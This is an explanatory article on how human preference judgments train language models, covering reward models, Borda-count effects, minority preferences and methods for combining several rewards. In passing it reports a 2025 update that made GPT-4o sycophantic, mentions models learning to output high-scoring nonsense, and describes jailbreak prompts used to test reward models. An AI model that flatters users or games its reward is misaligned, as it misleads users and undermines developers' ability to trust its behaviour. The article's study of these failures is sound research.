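# Testing a fine-tuned language model against many different human preferences

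## How human feedback becomes a training signal

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This doesn't determine how a model should answer a person, so developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further to shift it towards some kinds of response and away from others. They base much of this further training on people's judgments about which responses are better, a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

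The people who give these judgments want different things. Some prefer short answers and others thorough ones, and a joke that pleases one reader offends another. But fine-tuning produces one model for all of them. Testing that model against many preferences means checking how it behaves by the standards of each kind of person and on each quality people care about. This is hard partly because training discards most of the information about who wanted what.

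*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. The landmark for language models is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned on the judgments of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The method relies largely on comparisons because, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains, people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

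### From two responses to a recorded choice

Suppose a user pastes a university application essay into a chatbot and asks, "What do you think of this?" Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The policy generates two responses. One says bluntly that the opening is a cliché, the second page repeats the first, and the essay needs rewriting. The other praises the choice of subject and gently suggests that the opening could be a little stronger. A paid annotator reads both and picks the blunt one. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response become one row in the training data.

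This row is a preference signal, which is any record of what people want from a model, such as a choice between two responses, a rating, a thumbs-up, or a survey answer. It omits the annotator's reason and the hidden context, meaning anything that influenced the feedback but is unavailable to the later stages of training. For example, the annotator may be a retired editor who thinks praise wastes a writer's time. The annotator also did not write the essay. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own data, where contractors judged responses to other people's prompts and had to guess what each prompt's author had intended.

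The InstructGPT team collected comparisons by having a contractor rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The full set covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most of the comparisons. Contractors whose judgments went into training agreed about 73% of the time, so a second contractor would have disagreed with many of the labels, but there is no way to identify which ones from a single label per comparison.

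### From choices to a score

Developers cannot ask an annotator about every response the policy might produce, so they train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt *x* and two responses *a* and *b* with rewards *r(x, a)* and *r(x, b)*,

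$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the blunt response 2.0 and the gentle one 0.9, the difference is 1.1. σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose the blunt response about three times out of four. Equal scores would give 0.5.

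Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each row is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gave the blunt response a probability of 0.75 and the annotator chose it, the penalty is 0.29. If the annotator chose the other response, the penalty is 1.39 and the correction to the scores is three times as strong. Over many such rows, the corrections in the two directions cancel when the gap between the two scores predicts the observed proportion of choices.

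Two features of the formula matter for testing. First, it uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons within prompts cannot show that a response to one prompt deserves a higher score than a response to another. Second, a predicted 75% preference for a blunt response could mean that every annotator chooses it three times in four, or that three quarters of annotators always choose it and the rest never do. The reward model assigns the same score gap in both cases.

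*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when annotators truly disagree, fitting a reward model becomes a way of combining votes as well as estimating a shared standard. It is closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others.

### From the score to a changed model

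In reinforcement learning against a reward model, the policy generates responses to a stream of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then raises the probability of responses that scored well and lowers it for those that scored badly. InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much any one update can change the policy. No human takes part at this stage. If the reward model gives higher scores to blunt criticism, the policy becomes more likely to criticise bluntly for every user who asks about an essay, including users unlike anyone who supplied a label.

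Left alone, this process goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what annotators saw. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite experiments in which language models optimised without a restraint often learned to output nonsense that scored well. The standard restraint is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base model, which is the same model before this fine-tuning. Training then maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form:

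$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the base model chooses between only two responses, giving the blunt one 20% and the gentle one 80%. With the reward gap of 1.1 and β = 1, the blunt response rises to 43%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, it rises to 95%, even though the annotators split three to one in both cases. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in behaviour, so a minority's preference can almost disappear from the output while still being clear in the data.

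*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. The paper shows that solving the equation above for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the base model's, plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, that term cancels, and developers can train the policy directly on the recorded pairs. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the policy orders the pair wrongly. In the example above, with β = 1, the blunt response rose from 20% to 43%, a log ratio of 0.76, and the gentle one fell from 80% to 57%, a log ratio of −0.34. The difference between the log ratios is 1.1, which matches the original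 reward gap.

DPO is simpler to run, but it still assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of reward. Newer methods also don't remove the need for human judgment in a case like the essay. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a model for passing an automatic check of correctness, but Liu and colleagues observe that such checks do not directly capture tone, style or helpfulness.

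### Several objectives and several people

Feedback varies for two reasons, which are easy to confuse because both end up in the same column of recorded choices. One person may weigh several objectives, which are named qualities used to score a response, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. Different people may also want different things. The essay shows how these two sources of variety interact. Suppose everyone agrees on how candid and how kind each response is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each reader's overall verdict is a weighted average of those two scores.

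| Response | Candour | Kindness | Reader who weights candour 80%, kindness 20% | Reader who weights candour 30%, kindness 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Gentle | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The readers agree on every entry in the candour and kindness columns but still choose opposite responses. An evaluator who measured only candour and kindness would describe both responses correctly but wouldn't learn which reader each one suits. Measuring only each reader's satisfaction would show who was dissatisfied, but not which quality of the response was the cause. People can also differ over a single objective, such as length, when one wants a paragraph and another wants a page.

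Research tends to study one source at a time. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) examines when a single model can satisfy two named objectives together and when it must trade one off against the other. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) starts with a population of annotators, each with their own unknown reward function. A user group is a set of these annotators whose preferences an evaluator measures together because they share a trait, such as age, or a goal, such as getting into university.

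The priority given to each objective can change even when the people involved stay much the same, as it did in the InstructGPT project. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness, including when a user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. "Preferred by the labelers" therefore meant something different in the training data than in the results.

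Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish annotators who share one reward function but differ in reliability from annotators whose reward functions differ. The standard model of reliability multiplies the reward gap by a number for each annotator, which is lower for those who make more mistakes. With a gap of 1.1 and a reliability of 0.5, the chance of choosing the blunt response falls from 75% to 63%. Any positive reliability keeps that chance above 50%, so the model treats the choices of someone who prefers gentle criticism as errors.

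### What training in fact rewarded

Developers may specify a separate reward for each objective and then choose how to combine them, but many preferences influence the policy without being specified this way. The effective reward signal for an objective or user group is what training actually rewarded, whether or not anyone specified it as a separate reward. In the essay example, nobody specified a reward for bluntness, but training rewarded it because of who the annotators were and what they happened to choose.

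In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the company's own tentative diagnosis, and it doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes. On this account, the pressure against flattery fell although nobody had set out to reduce it, which shows why a list of intended rewards is a poor guide to what training actually rewards.

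For an ideally trained policy, the log ratio from DPO recovers the total effective reward, but it does not show how much of that total comes from candour or kindness, or from editors or students. To distinguish these, an evaluator has to use per-objective evaluation, which means testing and reporting behaviour separately for each objective or user group instead of as one average.

### One reward function, many people

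Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody can train a system to match everyone's preferences at once, and described their own model as fitted to the preferences of particular contractors who followed the researchers' instructions. A year later, Casper and colleagues wrote that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They called this a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that developers could fully overcome it only by using a method other than RLHF. They cited agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators and researchers in three well-known projects. They also wrote that developers commonly model disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail when people differ.

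Developers can reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that take information about the annotator as an additional input, so that the same response can score differently for an editor and a nervous student. In their 2026 review, they ask whether developers should estimate the average person's preferences, those of a subgroup, those of an individual, or a compromise that holds up reasonably well across people. They also ask when sparse and conflicting comparisons contain enough information to estimate any of these. Choosing among these targets is partly a moral and political decision, so more data will not settle it.

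Whichever target the developer picks, an average can hide failure on the others. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers. In the first group 80% of people prefer answer A, and in the second 20% do. A model chooses A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Over the whole population, both the people and the model choose A half the time, so the averages match exactly, although the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the model behaves acceptably by each signal, as well as on average.

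## What one reward model learns when people disagree

A reward model has to give each response a single score, even when the people whose choices it was trained on would score that response very differently. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how that score depends on hidden context, the influences on people's feedback that the reward model never receives. In most datasets, hidden context includes the annotator's identity. It also includes the objective, if the developer merged judgments of helpfulness from some annotators with judgments of harmlessness from others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count facts that only the annotator knew and lapses of attention.

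In their hypothetical example, a company's chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the students who need the information to see how they could afford college. It can happen even if every customer answers honestly, because income affects their choices and the reward model has no record of their incomes.

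### Scores follow the Borda count

Let *p(a, b)* be the share of all comparisons between responses *a* and *b* that *a* wins, whoever made them. The Borda count of *a* is its average win rate over the set *A* of candidate responses, where a response ties with itself:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula scores *a* above *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count. The reason lies in the point at which training stops adjusting a score. Leaving aside a small correction term, that happens when the wins the model predicts for *a*, added up over all its opponents, equal the wins in the data:

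$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

A higher score raises every term on the left, so if *a* scores above *b*, *a* has a larger predicted total and must also have a larger observed total. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

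The result can be odd. For example, suppose 60% of users rank response x first, y second and z third, while the other 40% rank y first, z second and x third.

| Response | Win rate against x | Win rate against y | Win rate against z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| z | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Response y has the highest average, so it gets the highest reward, although 60% of users prefer x to y. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these win rates gives y a score of 0, x a score of −0.31 and z a score of −1.55. The fitted model predicts that x beats y 42% of the time. No three scores can reproduce all three win rates, and the best overall fit reverses the majority preference between x and y.

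If the developer never collects comparisons with z, then x beats y by 0.6 to 0.4 and gets the higher reward, even though nobody's opinion of x or y has changed. Response y led because it easily beat z, so the ranking of the good responses depends partly on which other responses are in the pool. In practice, that pool is whatever the policy generated when the developer collected the data.

### What happens to strong preferences

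The table records how many people prefer one response to another, but not how strongly. Suppose that in the Pell Grant case, 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit when a response uses space on the grant, while the other 20%, low-income students, gain 20 units. Including the information then produces an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per customer. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be a loss of 0.4. Including the information is better in the first case and worse in the second, but the table records the same choices in both, with 80% against the information and 20% for it.

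The average benefit in this calculation is the expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm working from such comparisons can always rank responses by expected utility, even with unlimited data. Least-squares regression on direct reports of utility would recover it, though this assumes that people use the same numerical scale. The Borda count instead averages the response's percentile in each person's ranking of all the candidates. A response that would change a student's life therefore gets the same top percentile as one that is merely the best on a dull list.

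Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a reason to underweight extreme preferences in this way, which is that a system serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also note that the Borda ranking generally matches the ranking by expected utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, as ordinary inattention may come close to doing. The two rankings differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, as it is with the grant.

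Borda voting also rewards dishonesty, as voting theorists have long known. In the example above, users who prefer x can help it win by claiming to like z more than y, while still ranking x first. If just over a third of them do this, y's average falls below 0.6 and x wins. Paid annotators may have little reason to try this, but users who know that a product is trained on their ratings might.

### How far average welfare can fall

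Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with distortion, a quantity from voting theory. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A training method's distortion is this ratio for the worst possible population of users. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that training may deliver only half the achievable average utility.

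They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that the number of users is unlimited, and that each user chooses at random according to their own Bradley-Terry formula. A user prefers *a* to *b* with probability σ(*k*(*u(a)* − *u(b)*)), where a larger *k* means more consistent choices. They analyse one prompt at a time. The randomness makes the problem easier than the Pell Grant calculation, in which each customer's choice was fixed, because people who barely care choose almost at random and the frequencies therefore partly reflect how strong preferences are. When choices are fixed, the distortion of the Borda count has no upper limit.

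Choices still give incomplete information about the strength of preferences, because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. When *k* = 4.6, a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. A utility gap of 0.01 moves the choice probability about 1.15 percentage points away from 50%. A gap of 1, a hundred times as large, moves it only 49 points, whereas a straight line would give 115. Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a population in which a small group places the maximum value on one response and everyone else is mildly against it, with the groups sized so that every pair splits evenly. That response is up to 115/49, or about 2.3, times as good on average as any other, but the vote totals don't distinguish it from the others. When each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this figure.

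Their bounds put the distortion of ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty above 2.34 and at most 2.34 squared, about 5.5. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible distortion of 2.34. It looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in head-to-head votes. In the example of x, y and z, it selects x whether or not z is in the pool.

The KL penalty makes the worst case for RLHF much worse. Suppose annotators compare responses *a* and *b* almost entirely with a third response, *c*, which the base model hardly ever writes. A large majority likes *c* best, gets a little value from *a*, and gets none from *b*. A tiny minority values only *b*, and is just large enough that *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, so the reward model scores *b* above *a*. Because the penalty keeps *c* out of reach, training favors *b* over *a*, even though *b* has far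 lower average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that this loss can grow exponentially with *k*, and can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

These worst-case results don't estimate the loss in any real population. The exponential result also depends on annotators comparing responses that differ greatly from those the base model writes. That is more typical of reusing an old dataset than of collecting new comparisons from the model being trained. Gölz and colleagues have no upper bound for the second case and list it as an open question.

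The results also apply to common evaluations such as Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that shows users responses from two anonymous models and fits a single Bradley-Terry model to their votes. Another model on the list may therefore be several times more useful to the average user than the top-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues add that the ranking depends on which pairs of models users compare, and that the leaderboard deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

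### Recording the context

If a developer knows who made each choice, the context need not be hidden from the reward model. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) develops a reward model that takes facts about the user, such as age and education, as an additional input. This can help when the annotators differ from the eventual users, as in one of the paper's examples, where college students supply the feedback for a model that preschool children will use.

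Such a model needs a weight for every combination of a personal trait and a feature of the response. With 20 traits and the 12,288 features in the last layer of GPT-3, that makes 245,760 weights. Lee and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that a few underlying tastes account for most of the interaction. With three tastes, the model would need 36,924 weights. The approach still covers only recorded traits, which may not include a student's income.

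### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL) for data whose context nobody recorded. The reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. The simpler version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, which describe a bell curve. The categorical version spreads probability over a set of evenly spaced scores.

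Training then asks how likely it is that a score drawn at random from *a*'s distribution exceeds one drawn from *b*'s. For bell curves this probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The penalty for each recorded choice has the same form as before. Suppose the blunt and gentle comments on the application essay have means of 2.0 and 0.9. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that people choose the blunt comment 78% of the time. If the blunt comment's standard deviation is 3, the prediction falls to 64%. A wide distribution fits a response that sometimes loses to poor alternatives and sometimes beats excellent ones, a pattern that no single score can reproduce.

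An evaluator can summarise the result for a whole dataset with an explained-variance measure:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}.$$

The numerator is the variation in mean scores across responses. The second term in the denominator is the average spread of each response's score distribution. If *r*² is 0.9, the text of the responses accounts for 90% of the variation in scores and, under the model, hidden context accounts for the other 10%. Collecting more comparisons would not remove that 10%, because it reflects disagreement.

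Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers merged the halves and hid which instruction applied to each row. With the bell-curve version, *r*² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 on the mixture. The corresponding values for the categorical version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the objectives lowered *r*² in both versions, so DPL detected the hidden context without labels for it. But 0.53 was the value for the mixture in the bell-curve version and for harmlessness alone in the categorical version. *r*² therefore means little without a comparable dataset, and it doesn't identify the hidden context.

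The researchers also used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. For each prompt, they paired a safe response with a harmful one and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. They separately measured how often the reward model agreed with annotators about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Scores the harmful response higher | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
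|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, bell curve, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, bell curve, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of the predicted distribution, near the bottom of its range. A harmful but useful answer tends to have a high mean score, but the two sets of annotators would disagree about it, which tends to widen the spread and lower the first percentile. The gain comes entirely from using this cautious score. When judged by its mean scores, DPL did worse on the jailbreak prompts than the standard model. The experiment tested only reward models, and the researchers inferred how a chatbot trained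 on these scores would behave.

DPL does not record which people are at each end of a distribution. Suppose responses A and B both delight one group and annoy another, while C does the reverse. All three can have the same mean and spread. But a conversation containing A and B annoys the same group twice, whereas one containing B and C gives each group a response it likes. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this objection for tasks with several steps in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, and accept that it doesn't matter when the aim is to judge the risk of a single response. It does matter when testing a model on many prompts, because the tester needs to know whether the same people are dissatisfied each time.

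### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the objection that one reward model cannot represent a diverse population, and proposes training several. When a model is fitted to pooled choices, the training target is the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose a group supplying 80% of the data chooses response *a* 90% of the time, and the other group chooses it 20% of the time. The pooled figure is 76%, which is 14 points from the majority's figure and 56 from the minority's. The paper's general result is that the error for a group grows with the distinctiveness of its preferences and with the share of the data that comes from other people.

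From this, Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower limit on what each group loses, compared with the policy it would get if training used its preferences alone. They call this an impossibility result, but the comparison is strict, because no single policy can match the ideals of two groups that want opposite things. Their own method also trains a single policy, so it can only change how the loss is shared.

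The method first sorts the annotators into groups. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The developer must know which rows of data came from the same person and must choose the number of groups in advance. Reinforcement learning then follows a max-min objective. At every step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to try to raise that reward.

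In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the training data had equal numbers from both, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 71.6% and 42.0%, which is worse than chance for the minority. Overall accuracy, which the study calculates by weighting both groups equally, fell from 68.6% to 56.8%. With the same ten-to-one ratio in the test sample, overall accuracy would have been 69%, about the same as with equal groups, and the model's failure on the minority would have been hidden.

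Chakraborty and colleagues then compared trained policies with the original model on 50 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. The max-min policy won 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. The policy trained on the ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1%, respectively. The gap for the minority is seven or eight prompts, although two other pairs of groups showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, so these results don't show that the method can sort real people, whose tastes overlap more.

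The main objection to the max-min objective is that it compares reward scores between groups. Recorded choices fix only differences in score, so each group's scale has an arbitrary zero. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that including the information lowers high-income students' score by 1 and raises low-income students' score by 2. If both groups start at 0, including it reduces the lower of the two scores from 0 to −1, so the max-min rule leaves it out. If high-income students start at 10 because they are better off anyway, including it raises the lower score from 0 to 2, so the rule puts it in. The recorded choices are the same in both cases. Somebody has to choose the starting points, and the fairness of the result depends on that choice. A small group with low scores can also steer most of the training, however much this harms everyone else. *MPO* (2025), which proposes another way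 to mix policies trained on different preferences, also describes the max-min approach as having notable practical limitations.

### Keeping a set of reward functions

Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, a method from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, produces a set of reward functions instead of settling on one compromise during training, and leaves the choice among them until later. It treats every recorded comparison as a separate test, which a reward function passes by scoring the preferred response higher. A function is Pareto-optimal if no other function passes all the same tests and at least one more. If people never make mistakes, the best function for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal, because another function could pass additional tests only by failing some of that group's tests.

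The search starts with a random collection of reward functions. The algorithm shuffles the comparisons and works through them in order, discarding the functions that fail each one, until one function is left. It skips any comparison that every remaining function fails. It repeats this with new shuffles to select a population of functions, makes small random changes to them, and begins again. Because the order changes with each shuffle, a minority's choices sometimes take priority. The method doesn't need group labels or annotator identities.

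On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average score over the set favoured the harmful response for 17.6% of jailbreak prompts, against 25.1% for the standard reward model. Agreement on helpfulness was 66.1%, about two points lower than the standard model's. Using the set's tenth percentile instead of its average reduced the jailbreak figure to 15.0%, slightly worse than the best DPL result. An evaluator needs a few comparisons from a particular group's members to find a function that suits that group. In a simple simulation with two groups, a sample 2% as large as the training data was enough to find a suitable function for each.

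The guarantee depends heavily on annotators making no mistakes. An annotator who misreads a response also creates a test, and a reward function that passes it by reproducing the error can be Pareto-optimal. The set may therefore include preferences that no real group holds, and it is a separate question whether the data could ever distinguish these from real ones. The search also compares functions only with others in the current population, so it may never find the one that suits a real group. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say more study is needed to establish when the search would find the full Pareto-optimal set.

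## How several objectives are combined in training, and when they conflict

Hidden context causes less trouble when developers name the objectives in advance and collect a separate score for each. A comment on the application essay then gets one score for candour and another for kindness, so nobody has to work out afterwards that annotators were using two standards. But developers still have to combine the scores, because reinforcement learning uses a single number to determine which responses become more likely.

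### The weighted sum

The usual method multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results:

$$r(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y).$$

In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) give each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and train a separate policy for each set of weights. They aim for a Pareto front, a set of policies in which none can improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Groups with different priorities can then pick the policy that suits them.

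Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes people's preferences add up in this way. Suppose the blunt comment on the essay scores 0.9 for candour and 0.2 for kindness, the gentle one scores 0.4 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.55 for both. A reader who insists on at least 0.5 for each quality can accept only the third comment. But no choice of weights ranks it first, because with weights that sum to 1 its total is always 0.55, while the better of the other two always totals more than 0.6.

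A weight's effect also depends on the scale of its reward. If candour is scored from 0 to 1 and kindness from 0 to 100, and the two have equal weights, the kindness score will decide almost every comparison. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes training with two rewards, one based on voting among the model's own answers and the other on the model's certainty. When the researchers added the two without first adjusting for scale, the certainty reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates, and the trained model became less accurate.

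### How GRPO loses information

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO, because it does without the extra model that PPO uses to estimate how well a response ought to score. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of *G* responses, and the algorithm compares each total reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

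The result *A* is called the advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every prompt on a similar scale, whether its responses earned very different or nearly equal rewards.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this division when the reward is a sum. Its example has two responses to each prompt and two objectives, each of which a response either meets (1) or fails (0). The last column gives the result of the paper's own method, which the next subsection explains.

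| Total rewards of the two responses | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.41 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

When GRPO trains a model to write comments that are both candid and kind, it reinforces a comment with both qualities only as strongly as one that is just candid, if the alternative in each case has neither.

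Adding the rewards also hides how much each one contributed to the total. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO treats any two responses with the same weighted sum identically. With equal weights, a candid but unkind comment is treated the same as a kind but evasive one if their scores add up to the same total.

One possible fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which would give advantages of ±0.5 in the first row and ±1 in the second. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this on a task where a model had to call the right software tool and write the call in a required format. The model learned to choose tools about as well as before, but none of its test outputs were correctly formatted.

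### Normalising each reward separately

Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), applies the GRPO formula to each reward separately and only then adds the results:

$$A_j = w_1 A_{1,j} + w_2 A_{2,j} + \dots + w_n A_{n,j}.$$

The first step divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which removes differences in scale between rewards. A final step rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding objectives does not make the updates larger.

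GDPO gives no training signal when two objectives are exactly opposed and equally weighted. The paper states that GDPO would assign non-zero advantages to three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one objective and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the advantages would be zero, because each response's two normalised scores cancel.

The measured gains over GRPO are moderate. The table shows results for three models. Two were trained to solve competition mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and tested on problems from the AIME competition. The third was trained on tool calling.

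| Task and model size | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

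Both methods made the AIME answers much shorter and lowered accuracy, though GDPO lowered it less. In a coding task with three rewards, the two methods passed almost the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers on all four benchmarks.

### Using correlations between rewards

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the denominator of the GRPO formula. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward that varies over a wide numerical range can dominate the total variance. In the paper's example, four responses receive three rewards. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, while the third is only weakly related to them. But the third reward's variance makes up 91% of the total, so it largely determines the size of the update.

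CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which does not depend on scale. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage of response *j* is

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_{l}\big(r_{l,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_l)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l}\sum_{m}\rho_{lm}}},$$

where ρ is the correlation between rewards *l* and *m* within the group. Each reward that varies contributes 1 for its correlation with itself. When rewards agree, the denominator grows and the update shrinks; when they conflict, the update grows.

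CorrGRPO solves a different problem from GDPO. Its numerator is the same as GRPO's, so it changes how much each prompt counts but not which responses it favours. A reward with a large range still dominates the choice between responses. CorrGRPO also gives the same advantages for the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) in the two-response example. In the first case, one reward varies and the denominator is 1, so the advantages are ±0.5. In the second, two perfectly correlated rewards give a denominator of 2, so the advantages are again ±0.5.

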